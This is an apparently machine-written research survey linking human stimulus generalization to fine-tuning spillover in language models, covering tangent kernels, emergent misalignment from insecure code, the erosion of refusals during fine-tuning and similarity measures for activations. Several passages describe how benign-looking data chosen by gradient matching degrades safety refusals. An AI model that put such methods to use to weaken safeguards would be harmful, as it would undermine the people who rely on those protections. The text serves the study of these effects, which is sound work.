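There is moderate evidence that people follow the principle, which predicts that a feature counts for more in judgments of similarity when fewer objects share it. Peterson and Griffiths estimated the weight of each feature in 15 categories of objects, such as birds and tools. The correlation between the logarithm of a feature's weight and the logarithm of the number of objects with that feature averaged −0.43. In 17 older datasets it averaged −0.63, but many of those correlations rest on very few features. The correlation for fish, for example, is a perfect −1.00 because it is based on only two features.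 For photographs, with features taken from an image-recognition network, the average was −0.42.

Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, compared two kinds of theory that disagree about how the number of examples affects generalization. Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026), in *Is Generalization General?*, describe the experiment, in which people saw either 4 or 12 examples of a category. Seeing 12 examples narrowed generalization when people were learning only that category, but broadened it when they were also learning a second one. We would expect broadening if people compare each new item with all the examples they remember and add up the similarities.

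### Direction and context

In 1977 Amos Tversky objected to treating similarity as a distance at all. The distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, but people are more willing to say that North Korea is like China than that China is like North Korea. Judgments of similarity also depend on the context, whereas the distance between two fixed points does not. Tversky proposed that people compare features instead. In Tversky's model, the similarity of y to x is

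$$S(y,x) = \theta f(Y \cap X) - \alpha f(Y - X) - \beta f(X - Y)$$

where Y and X are the two sets of features, f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. The first term counts shared features, and the other two subtract the features that only y or only x has. If α is larger than β, features found only in y do more to reduce the similarity. People who know less about North Korea than about China will then find North Korea more similar to China than the reverse.

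Chater and Vitányi attribute some asymmetries to memory. People tend to remember complicated shapes as simpler than they were, so they mistake complicated things for simple ones more often than the reverse. On this view, the underlying distance can still be symmetrical.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths had a different reply. They treated each feature as a candidate region containing everything that has the feature. The probability of extending a property from x to y is the total weight of the features they share, divided by the total weight of all the features of x. Suppose A has two equally weighted features and B has the same two plus two more of equal weight. The probability is 1 from A to B, but only 0.5 from B to A. Kosaki and Pearce found a similar asymmetry in rats, which generalized more readily from a narrow panel to a wide one than from a wide panel to a narrow one.

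The psychologist Dedre Gentner objected that this formula gets the direction people usually prefer backwards. China has more known features than North Korea, so the formula predicts that a property is harder to extend from China to North Korea than the other way round. But people find it more natural to say that North Korea resembles China than that China resembles North Korea. The formula may still be right about how people extend properties, if they judge similarity in a different way. For forecasting, how people extend properties matters more than how they judge similarity.

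Researchers account for context in two main ways. Nosofsky assumes that attention can change the distances, for instance by stretching a dimension that matters for the task. Tenenbaum and Griffiths assume that a different context brings different candidate regions to mind. If a healthy patient has a hormone level of 60, a level of 51 is slightly more likely to be healthy than a level of 50. But if 60 is an example of a mathematical concept, 50 is a better guess than 51, because it is also even and a multiple of ten. On either account, a single set of distances isn't enough for every kind of training. Context can matter a lot in a language model too. In Betley and colleagues' comparison, the same insecure code caused no broad misalignment when users had asked for it.

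### A test with photographs

Most tests of Shepard's law used small sets of simple stimuli, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of stimuli. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law on 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables, using 605,019 judgments. Of these, 214,200 came from an earlier study in which people rated the similarity of two pictures from 0 to 10. For the rest, 2,406 people in the United States judged how likely the animal in one picture was to have a certain enzyme if the animal in the other picture had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could rely on knowledge of biology.

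Marjieh and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to place the pictures in a four-dimensional space, with a separate space for each category and type of question. They then fitted an exponential curve and several alternatives to the judgments. The table gives the percentage of the variation between pairs that each curve explained.

| Pictures | Similarity: exponential | Similarity: straight line | Generalization: exponential | Generalization: straight line |
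|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 85.4 | 78.4 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Fruits | 57.5 | 44.1 | 32.0 | 30.1 |
| Vegetables | 64.5 | 50.9 | 20.2 | 18.4 |

The exponential was clearly better for similarity, but only about two percentage points better for generalization. A quadratic curve did almost as well as the exponential throughout and bent the same way, while a much more flexible curve hardly improved on either. The results support a curve that levels off, but don't show that it must be exponential. The fitted exponential included a constant, so it did not have to fall to zero as Shepard's does.

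The low percentages for generalization are partly due to noise. Two random halves of the vegetable ratings had a correlation of only 0.19. After a correction for noise, the correlation between the exponential curve and the data averaged 0.96 across the six sets of judgments. The experiment used only one invented property, and people might rely on different features to judge whether two vegetables share another property, such as taste.

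### Generalizing by a rule

People sometimes generalize by a rule instead of by similarity. Someone who learns that a dark grey square predicts a reward and a lighter one does not may remember the rewarded shade, or may conclude that darker is better. If people rely on similarity, the response gradient peaks at or near the rewarded shade, perhaps shifted slightly darker (a peak shift), and declines for much darker squares. If they follow the rule, the gradient keeps rising or levels off at a maximum as the squares get darker, so black gets at least as strong a response as the rewarded shade.

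A continued rise could also mean that people generalize by similarity so broadly that the test never reaches the point of decline. Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, separated the two explanations by asking for a second judgment. Students learned to tell apart the works of two artists. Each work was a pattern of nine coloured circles, and one artist's circles differed slightly from the other's in size and colour, for example by being larger and bluer. The researchers told each student which difference to attend to, then tested them with more extreme patterns. Students named the artist and also rated how typical the pattern was of that artist's work.

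One group had learned a rule that worked on every test trial. As the patterns became more extreme, these students answered more accurately but rated the patterns as less typical. They knew the extreme patterns looked unlike the ones they had studied, so broad similarity does not explain their answers.

For the other group, the rule worked on only half the trials, and the researchers looked at the answers on those trials. Accuracy rose for slightly more extreme patterns and then fell, as in peak shift. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.037, against a threshold of 0.033). A later analysis of the order of trials suggested that these students followed the rule after trials where it had worked and relied on similarity after trials where it had not. People seem to learn both the rule and the particular examples, and to use one or the other depending on circumstances.

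The wording of the test question can also affect the shape of the gradient. Lee and colleagues taught people about two shades of grey, which they described as minerals. Some people learned that one shade led to an outcome called "Agog", and others that it belonged to a category called "Agog". Earlier research had suggested that people rely more on similarity when predicting outcomes and more on rules when sorting things into categories. In the first experiment, with 277 people, the researchers found no clear difference in gradient shape between the two tasks once they had matched the test questions. However, gradients with a peak were about 20 percentage points more common when the question mentioned only one outcome or category than when it asked people to weigh both possibilities.

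The shape of a gradient therefore reflects more than what people learned in training. Most people in this experiment seemed to follow a rule. Of the 265 people the statistical model confidently classified, only 34 had gradients with a peak. The researchers suspect that the stimuli encouraged rule-following, because shades of grey have obvious extremes in black and white. They also plotted responses against the physical shades without converting them to psychological distances.

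A second experiment, with 245 people, did find a difference between the tasks. People who had learned categories treated "not Agog" much like a second category, so their answers about it nearly mirrored their answers about "Agog". Those who had learned to predict outcomes gave flatter gradients for "no Agog", and more of those gradients had a peak. Lee and colleagues suggest that people expect categories, but not outcomes, to exclude one another.

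If a language model learns a rule from fine-tuning, the trained behaviour could be strongest in cases that look least like the training data. A forecast based on distance would then be wrong about the cases where the side effect was worst.

### Measuring distance independently

Multidimensional scaling calculates distances from how often learners confuse items, so using those distances to explain the confusions would be circular. Shepard's claim about the shape of the curve largely avoids this problem, because the scaling works with any falling curve. But forecasting how far a behaviour will spread requires distances measured in some other way.

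Researchers can measure distance in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. Nosofsky derived a map of a set of stimuli from how people identified them, then used it to predict how people would sort the same stimuli into categories under four conditions. Researchers can also ask people how similar things are. Marjieh and colleagues had people rate similarity and generalization separately, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Noise in the ratings probably lowered all three figures, but they give a better idea of how well similarity predicts generalization than a curve does when its distances come from the same judgments it is fitted to.

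Chater and Vitányi define the distance between two representations as the length of the shortest computer program that turns one into the other, so their measure doesn't depend on behaviour. A photograph and its negative differ at almost every point but are very close by this measure, because a short program can swap black and white. They prove that a form of Shepard's law holds for this distance under weak assumptions. However, they describe the measure as an ideal that doesn't account for the limits of real minds, and using it still requires knowing how the learner represents each item. With a language model, researchers can at least record the activations before fine-tuning and calculate distances from those.

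Distances measured before training may also change during it. Shepard and Kannappan showed this in a small neural network whose 20 inputs stood for points along a single dimension such as pitch. Each input activated a set of internal units, some responding to a narrow range of neighbouring inputs and others to a wide range. Rewarding a response to one input strengthened the connections from the units it activated to that response. Because neighbouring inputs activated many of the same units, the response spread to them too, falling off exponentially with distance.

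The researchers then let training also adjust the connections from the inputs to the internal units. They taught the network ten responses in turn, each rewarded only for the same five neighbouring inputs. When they then trained a new response on an input at the edge of this group, the response fell off more sharply at the group's boundary than in the original network. The earlier training had in effect moved inputs on opposite sides of the boundary further apart. This change happened much more slowly than the network learned the responses, which suggests that distances measured before fine-tuning may be more reliable for a short run than for a long one.

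## How one training step changes other answers

In Shepard and Kannappan's small network, responses spread between inputs that shared connections. A language model uses the same billions of weights for every answer, so a training step that changes one answer can change any other. If the step is small enough, we can calculate these changes before taking it.

### The effect of a small step

The calculation uses gradients. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is a list with one number for each weight, giving the rate at which the quantity changes as that weight increases. Let f(x′) be one of the model's outputs on an input x′, such as the logarithm of the probability of a particular answer. Let L(x) be the loss on a training example x, a number that falls as the model gets better at that example. A training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

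$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(x)$$

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. To find the effect on f(x′), we multiply the change in each weight by the rate at which f(x′) responds to it, then add up the products:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x') - f(x') \approx -\eta\,\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla L(x)$$

The formula leaves out terms proportional to η², which hardly matter when the step is small. If the two gradients are at right angles, the step leaves f(x′) unchanged to this approximation.

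When the loss depends on a single output f(x), its gradient ∇L(x) is ∇f(x) multiplied by a number. The link between x and x′ is therefore the inner product ∇f(x′)·∇f(x), which researchers call the tangent kernel. It is large when the same adjustments to the weights would change both outputs.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the step depends on the answer's advantage r, which is how much better it scored than the model's typical answers to that prompt. If π(y|x) is the probability of the answer, the step adds ηr∇log π(y|x) to the weights. The effect on any other answer y′ to any other prompt x′ is then

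$$\Delta \log \pi(y'|x') \approx \eta\, r\,\nabla\log\pi(y'|x')\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$$

This formula covers stimulus generalization (where y′ is the same as y), response generalization (where x′ is the same as x) and emergent misalignment (where both differ). It also depends on the training prompt, so it could in principle give different results for insecure code that users asked for and the same code given to users who hadn't asked for it.

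The inner product is the same whichever behaviour is reinforced, but the effect on the other behaviour's probability can differ. If the right-hand side is 0.1, y′ becomes about 10.5% more probable. A probability of 20% then rises by 2.1 percentage points, while a probability of 1% rises by only 0.1. Reinforcing a rare behaviour can therefore add more to the probability of a common one than reinforcing the common one adds to the rare one.

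### Activations and error signals

Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply an incoming activation a by a table of weights W to produce z = Wa. During training, a procedure called backpropagation works out how the output f would respond to a change in each entry of z. The resulting list, δ, is the error signal. The gradient of f with respect to the weight in row i and column j is δᵢaⱼ, so for two inputs the layer's part of the tangent kernel is

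$$\sum_{i,j}\delta_i a_j\,\delta'_i a'_j = (a\cdot a')\,(\delta\cdot\delta')$$

The first factor is the similarity of the activations, and the second is that of the error signals. Suppose all four vectors have length 1, the activations have a cosine of 0.9 and the error signals have a cosine of −0.5. The product is 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45. With ηr = 0.1, rewarding the first answer lowers the log-probability of the second by 0.045, making it about 4% less likely even though the model represents the two prompts as nearly the same.

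Error signals often point in opposing directions. Suppose a model can reply only "yes" or "no" and gives each a probability of 0.5. At the last layer, the error signal for a token is a list with 1 for that token and 0 for the others, minus the model's current probabilities. This gives (0.5, −0.5) for "yes" and (−0.5, 0.5) for "no". Their inner product is −0.5, so rewarding "yes" to one question makes "no" less likely as the answer to a similar question. The drop is larger when the activations are more similar.

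Representational similarity is therefore one of two factors, along with the similarity of the error signals. It may be enough to predict whether the same behaviour will appear under another prompt, as with Zhao and colleagues' system prompts, because the error signals for the same words are then likely to be similar. For a complete model, we also have to add up the products of the two factors over all the layers and over every pair of tokens from the two answers. Using a single average activation for each answer loses some of this detail.

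In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) separates the last layer, which gives every possible next token a score, from the rest of the network. The activations entering this layer tend to be similar across texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. The lowest value in each model was slightly above zero. Tomihari proves that, as long as these similarities are not negative, the last layer's part of the update raises the rewarded token's score relative to all others, whatever text comes before it. By this reasoning, the last layer's update from rewarding "goblin" in one conversation favours the word in conversations on any topic. The other layers can strengthen or cancel this effect, and the model needs them to learn that a word belongs only in certain contexts.

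### Raising and lowering answers

The same step can affect an answer in opposite ways at different stages of training. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains this by splitting the effect of a step into three factors:

$$\Delta \log p(x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

𝒢 is the gap between the model's prediction for the training example and the correct answer. 𝒦 is the tangent kernel of the scores that the model turns into probabilities. 𝒜 adjusts for the requirement that the probabilities for x′ add up to one.

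The gap shrinks as the model learns the example. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1, the gap for that token is 0.9 in size. Once the probability reaches 0.9, the gap is only 0.1, and the example has about a ninth of its earlier influence on other answers. Two datasets with the same kernel can therefore cause different amounts of spillover if the model gives the correct tokens in one of them a lower probability.

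Ren first shows the effect on images of handwritten digits. One training step on a 4 made a network more likely to label a 9 as a 4 but hardly changed its answer for a 0. Ren then fine-tuned six language models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. For 500 of those prompts, Ren tracked the probability of the preferred answer and many others. The preferred answers became steadily more likely. Paraphrases of them became more likely at first and less likely later, while ungrammatical strings of words became less likely from the start.

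Ren attributes this to two opposing forces. A paraphrase becomes more probable because it is similar to the trained answer, but training also shifts probability from every alternative to the trained answer. As the model learns that answer, the gap between its predictions and the answer shrinks, and the upward force weakens until the downward force is stronger. Ungrammatical strings are too different from the trained answer for their probability to rise much. So a test early in fine-tuning could show a similar response becoming more common, and a later test of the same run could show it becoming rarer.

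One group of wrong answers kept becoming more likely. These were the preferred answers to other questions in the training set. Fine-tuning made each of them more likely as a reply to its own question, and some of that increase carried over to other questions. Ren suggests that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model repeats a phrase it learned in a different context.

Many training methods also lower the probability of bad answers, and this affects other answers in a less obvious way. Suppose a model chooses among four tokens, and a step that changes only the last layer penalises one of them. The step lowers the score of the penalised token and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. With a fairly large step, the probabilities change as follows:

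| Token | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70.8% | 45.4% |
| B | 25% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
| C | 10% | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| D | 5% | 1.3% | 5.9% |

Penalising answer D, which was already unlikely, also makes B and C less likely. All the lost probability goes to A, the most likely answer. Penalising A instead makes every other answer more likely. Ren calls the first pattern the squeezing effect and shows that it gets stronger as the penalised answer becomes less likely.

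This helps explain why direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, often makes both kinds of answer less likely after long training. In Ren's experiments, preferred answers, paraphrases and random strings all lost probability, which moved to whichever token was already most likely at each point. The rejected answers usually come from a dataset prepared in advance, so the model may have been unlikely to write them in the first place. Ren expects less squeezing when the model produces the answers itself during training, as in reinforcement learning, because those answers tend to be more probable.

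In Spence's theory of peak shift, withholding a reward only weakens the tendency to respond to similar stimuli. In a language model, penalising an answer must also make something else more likely, and the largest increase may be in a common habit that has little to do with the penalised answer.

### Whether the first step predicts the later ones

The formulas describe a single step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. Each step changes the weights, which changes the gradients. If the tangent kernel stayed the same throughout, we could measure it once before training and use it to calculate the whole run.

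Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured how much the kernel changes during fine-tuning. They computed it for pairs of inputs on the same subject as the training data, before fine-tuning and after each pass through the data, and took the cosine between the initial values and each later set. For Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks, the cosine was nearly always above 0.99 over ten passes. Full fine-tuning changed the kernel slightly more, with a cosine of about 0.985 for Qwen3-8B. In one Llama test, the cosine was still above 0.998 after 50 passes, although a learning rate a hundred times higher made training break down.

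These figures are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the cosine can stay above 0.99 even when the most similar pairs become the least similar. Suppose four entries in the table are 10.5, 9.5, 10.5 and 9.5 before training and 9.5, 10.5, 9.5 and 10.5 afterwards. The cosine is 0.995 because all the entries share a large common value. Tomihari found that activations are broadly alike, which suggests that real kernels may also have a large common part. Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from using the initial kernel throughout. At a cosine of 0.99, the limit is 14% of the kernel's overall size, which could be much larger than the part that links a training example to an unrelated question.

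Their tables also compare inputs on the same subject as the training data. To forecast emergent misalignment from insecure code, we would need the entries that link requests for code to questions about marriage, and those entries could change while the rest of the table stayed the same.

Ren's results support a more modest assumption. In the digit experiments, the size of the kernel changed a great deal during training, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable after roughly the first 30 of 1,000 passes. A stable ranking would be enough to predict which behaviours will change most, but not how much they will change.

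There is also some evidence that the kernel contains useful information that activations lack. Wang and colleagues used it to choose 9,000 general training examples that would help a model with a specialised task. On four tasks, an approximate kernel chose more helpful examples than similarity of activations did. The largest gain was on a test of reading contracts, where accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.7%. The other three gains were between 1.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The two methods also combined their similarity scores differently, so the kernel may not explain all of the improvement. These tests measured whether extra data improved a chosen skill, which is easier to look for than an unknown side effect.

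### A lower limit on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning cannot avoid changing a model's outputs on other inputs whose gradients overlap with those of the training examples. They also give a minimum size for this change.

Suppose a model's output is θ·x, where θ is its weights and x is the input. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is then x. Let x and x′ be inputs of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.3, and suppose we want to raise the output on x by 2. Gradient descent moves the weights by 2x, which is the smallest change that achieves this. The output on x′ also rises, by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, even though we trained only on x.

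With several training examples, gradient descent moves the weights along combinations of the examples' gradients. Awasthi and colleagues call the set of all such combinations the fine-tuning tangent space. They then ask how much the outputs on other inputs change when the weights move one unit within this space. The answer depends on the direction, and the smallest value, γ, is the tangent-space overlap. (They average the squared change over the other inputs and take the square root.) Their main theorem gives

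$$\text{spillover} \;\geq\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert d\rVert}{\sigma}\right)^{2}$$

where spillover is half the average squared change in the other outputs, d is the list of changes that the training examples require, and c is a constant. σ is the most that one unit of movement can change the training outputs.

The proof combines three facts: the weights have to move by at least ‖d‖/σ to produce the required changes, gradient descent keeps nearly all of this movement inside the tangent space, and each unit of movement there changes the other outputs by at least γ. For a nonlinear model, the proof also has to show that the curvature of the model's outputs cannot cancel the effect. This requires the gradients to change slowly and the weights to stay close to where they started.

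The theorem gives a minimum size for the change but not its direction, so it applies equally to harmful and harmless changes. Awasthi and colleagues point out that the minimum also gets weaker as the number of training examples grows, because γ refers to the least sensitive direction. With 6,000 examples of insecure code, at least one direction might have almost no effect on other answers. The guaranteed spillover would then be close to zero even if the actual spillover was large. The proof also assumes a squared-error loss, whereas language models normally train on the log-probabilities of tokens.

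Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial models. They created two groups of inputs, A and B, each lying close to a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space. After training a model on both groups, they changed the labels of a few inputs from A, fine-tuned the model on those inputs and measured how much its outputs on B changed. When the subspaces shared no directions, the average squared change was 0.0026 for a linear model and 0.0062 for a small network with one attention layer. When the subspaces shared all six directions, the changes were 0.1555 and 0.1493, respectively.

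These results fit the theory, but they don't show that similar gradients matter more than similar inputs. In the linear model the two kinds of similarity are identical, and in both models the researchers increased the overlap by making the inputs share more directions.

The researchers ran a second experiment to rule out closeness of the inputs as an explanation for spillover. They kept both groups centred on zero but gave B a larger spread, which put its inputs further from A's on average. Spillover increased with distance, so they conclude that closeness cannot explain it. However, increasing the spread this way only rescales the inputs, which still point in the same range of directions. In a linear model, doubling an input doubles the change in its output and so quadruples the squared change. The experiment therefore counts against straight-line distance as a predictor but not against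 cosine similarity, which ignores length.

Awasthi and colleagues also tried a common precaution, a penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values. The weights moved much less, but spillover remained large when the overlap was high. The linear example shows why. The shortest update that raises the output on x by 2 has a length of 2 and also changes the output on x′ by 0.6. An update at right angles to x′ could raise the output on x by the same amount without changing the output on x′, and its length would be only 2.1. A penalty on distance favours the shorter update, despite its side effect. To choose the longer one, developers would have to know in advance which other outputs they wanted to protect.

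None of the experiments used a language model, and Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of emergent misalignment still needs to be tested on one.

### When training changes direction

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when the first-order formula predicts no harm, because the gradient can change direction during training. The formula predicts no harm when the gradient of the fine-tuning data is at right angles to everything that affects refusal, so even a developer who knows what to protect could be falsely reassured.

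For example, suppose a model has two weights, u and v, where u affects only the new task and v affects refusals, and the fine-tuning loss is L = −u − uv. Starting from zero, the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step increases u and does not change v. Once u is above zero, increasing v also reduces the loss, so training starts to increase v too. After a short time t, u is about t and v is about t²/2.

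In general, if g is the gradient at the start and H is the table of rates at which the gradient changes as the weights move, the weights after time t have moved by about

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

The first-order formula includes only the first term. Even if g has no component in the directions that matter for safety, Hg can have one.

Springer and colleagues assume that the original model is already at its best on safety, so damage grows with the square of the distance moved in sensitive directions. That distance grows with the square of training time, t, so the damage grows with t⁴, and doubling a short training run multiplies it by 16. If the gradient points partly in a sensitive direction from the start, the damage grows with t², and doubling the run multiplies it by four. Harm from curvature would therefore be very hard to see early in training and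 then appear to arrive suddenly.

They describe the damage as inevitable, but this follows from their theorem only if Hg has a sizeable component in the sensitive directions. They didn't measure that component in a language model because the calculation required too much compute.

The argument doesn't necessarily conflict with a stable tangent kernel. A gradient for a whole dataset is an average over its examples. If one example pushes the model towards refusing and another pushes equally hard the other way, the average shows no effect. Once the model has learned the first example, the gap between its output and that example's target closes, and only the second push remains. This can happen even if the kernel never changes, and a forecast that followed each example separately would predict it. If the kernel changes, measurements from before training would miss the effect, however detailed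 they were.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. They then gave the models 520 harmful requests, and a judge model rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows average ratings for the original models and for those trained on five of the datasets. "Full" means training adjusted all the weights.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full |
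|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 general instructions chosen by gradient | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred ordinary maths problems made Qwen comply with far more harmful requests but had little or no effect on LLaMA. The researchers tried to explain such differences with an overlap score, which measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights in directions that matter for safe answers. With full fine-tuning, the harmful answers and the bad advice scored higher than the harmless datasets. But the instructions chosen by gradient scored much like harmless data, even though they did a lot of damage. Under LoRA, the score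 showed no clear relationship with harm.

The score can't be used to assess risk in advance, as Springer and colleagues propose, because it depends on the change in the weights, which is known only after training. It also doesn't test their theory about curvature, because it would be the same whether the weights moved in the sensitive directions from the first step or drifted there later.

Choosing instructions by gradient comes closer to forecasting which ones will do harm. An earlier research team developed this method, gradient matching, to find harmless-looking examples that damage safety. The chosen instructions came from the same collection as the random ones. Under full fine-tuning, they did more harm than the random ones in both models, and the difference was large in LLaMA (3.70 against 1.76). With LoRA, they did somewhat more harm in Qwen and slightly less in LLaMA.

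## Measuring similarity inside a language model

Selecting training data by gradient requires computing a gradient for every example, with one number for each of the model's weights. An activation has only a few thousand numbers, and the model produces it whenever it reads a text. Activation similarity is also one of the two factors in the tangent kernel, so most attempts to measure how similarly a model treats two inputs start by comparing activations.

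Predicting spillover requires comparing different inputs within one model, such as requests for code and questions about marriage. Researchers developed several of the best-known similarity measures to compare two models' activations on the same inputs. By design, these measures ignore some differences that matter within a single model.

### Averages and directions

The simplest measure is the cosine between the average activations of two sets of prompts. Averages from the same model tend to have a lot in common, whatever the prompts are about. Suppose three sets have averages of (10, 3, 0), (10, 0, 3) and (10, −3, 0). The cosine is 0.92 between the first and second and 0.83 between the first and third, so all three sets look alike. If we subtract the shared part, (10, 0, 0), the cosines become 0 and −1.

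This subtraction is called centring, and the result depends on which average we subtract. If we centre two sets on their own joint average, their cosine is always −1, so we need the average of a large and varied collection of texts. Centring also removes the shared part of the activations, which the tangent kernel includes and which helps to carry the effect of a training step to every other input. Centred cosines are better for ranking which inputs are most similar, but uncentred cosines better match what the kernel uses.

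An average also hides how much a set varies. A mixture of very friendly and very hostile messages can have the same average as a set of neutral ones. Subspace overlap compares the directions of variation instead. For each set, we find the k perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most, and write them as the columns of a table Q. The overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert Q_A^{\top}Q_B\rVert_F^2$$

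where the double bars with an F mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If A varies along the x and y axes, and B varies along the x axis and a line halfway between y and z, the overlap is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The measure ignores where each set lies along the shared directions, so friendly and hostile messages could overlap completely. It also rises with k. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, two unrelated sets overlap by about 0.02 on average when k is 100, and by 1 when k is 4,096.

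### Tables of similarities

Two networks may use different directions for the same thing, so we can't compare their activations entry by entry. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, gets around this by calculating the distance between every pair of inputs in each network separately and then correlating the two tables of distances:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y)=\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\bigl(D^X_{ij},\,D^Y_{ij}\bigr)$$

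Suppose the distances between three prompts are 1, 2 and 3 in one network and 2, 5 and 9 in another. RSA with a rank correlation gives a score of 1, because the pairs of prompts are in the same order of distance in both networks. The score doesn't reflect the size of the distances or the directions that separate the prompts.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced a related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares tables of inner products. If X and Y hold the centred activations of two networks, with one row per input, then

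$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

For three prompts with activations of −1, 0 and 1 in one network and −1, −1 and 2 in the other, CKA is 3²/(2 × 6) = 0.75. Unlike earlier measures, CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points.

CKA can also compare two conditions within one model. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses it to compare activations with and without a system prompt, and notes that CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, so identical scores need not mean identical activations. CKA also centres the activations, so if a system prompt added the same vector to the activation of every question, CKA at that layer would still be 1. Yet Mukherjee and colleagues made models give more unsafe advice by adding such a vector.

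Even in comparisons between networks, the standard version of CKA gives high scores to random numbers when there are few inputs and the activations are long. A formula cited in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) implies that the expected score for two unrelated sets of N activations, each P numbers long, is about P/(P + N + 1). For 100 prompts and activations of 4,096 numbers, that is 0.98. A debiased version of CKA removes this effect, and in the paper's tests it gave random data scores near zero.

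Debiasing doesn't make CKA robust to outliers. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove that moving a single input's activation far from the rest can bring CKA close to zero, even if the next layer ignores that direction and the network's output stays the same. CKA may also be a poor guide to differences in behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Across 16 kinds of image corruption, the correlation between CKA and differences in how well the networks performed ranged from −0.15 to 0.16.

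Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a more general correction. They repeatedly shuffle one network's activations, so that the activations no longer match the other network's inputs, and recalculate the score each time. A high value from these shuffled scores serves as a threshold τ. A real score s above the threshold becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and anything lower becomes zero. With a threshold of 0.976, a raw score of 0.98 becomes 0.17.

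The same procedure corrects for searching through layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the best of so many scores will be high partly by luck, so Gröger and colleagues repeat the search on the shuffled data. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence between large vision and language models disappeared from global measures such as CKA, but the models were still similar in which inputs were each other's nearest neighbours. Anyone who tries every layer and reports the one that best predicts spillover needs a similar correction.

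### Shared features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks an activation into recognisable parts. It rewrites the activation z as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands:

$$h=\operatorname{TopK}(W_e z-b),\qquad \hat z=W_d h+b$$

Here h lists how strongly each feature is active, and TopK sets all but the K largest values to zero. Training adjusts the tables W and the offset b to make ẑ as close to z as possible. Many of the resulting features each respond to a single concept, such as a mathematical definition.

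We can then compare two prompts by the features they activate. The Jaccard overlap is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two prompts each activate 30 features and share 10 of them, they activate 50 distinct features in total, so the overlap is 10/50 = 0.2. This measure ignores how strongly the features are active and what the model does with them. *PULSE* (2026) looks for features that indicate which worked examples will help a model when included in its prompt. Of the features that mattered in exactly two of its four datasets, 44.1% indicated helpful examples in one and unhelpful examples in the other.

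The features also depend on the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that only 20% of the features in one autoencoder had a single counterpart in another trained with a different random seed. Combinations of several features matched much better, so the autoencoders seem to divide up similar information in different ways. Retraining the autoencoder may therefore change a count of shared features, even though the language model is the same.

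### Gradients

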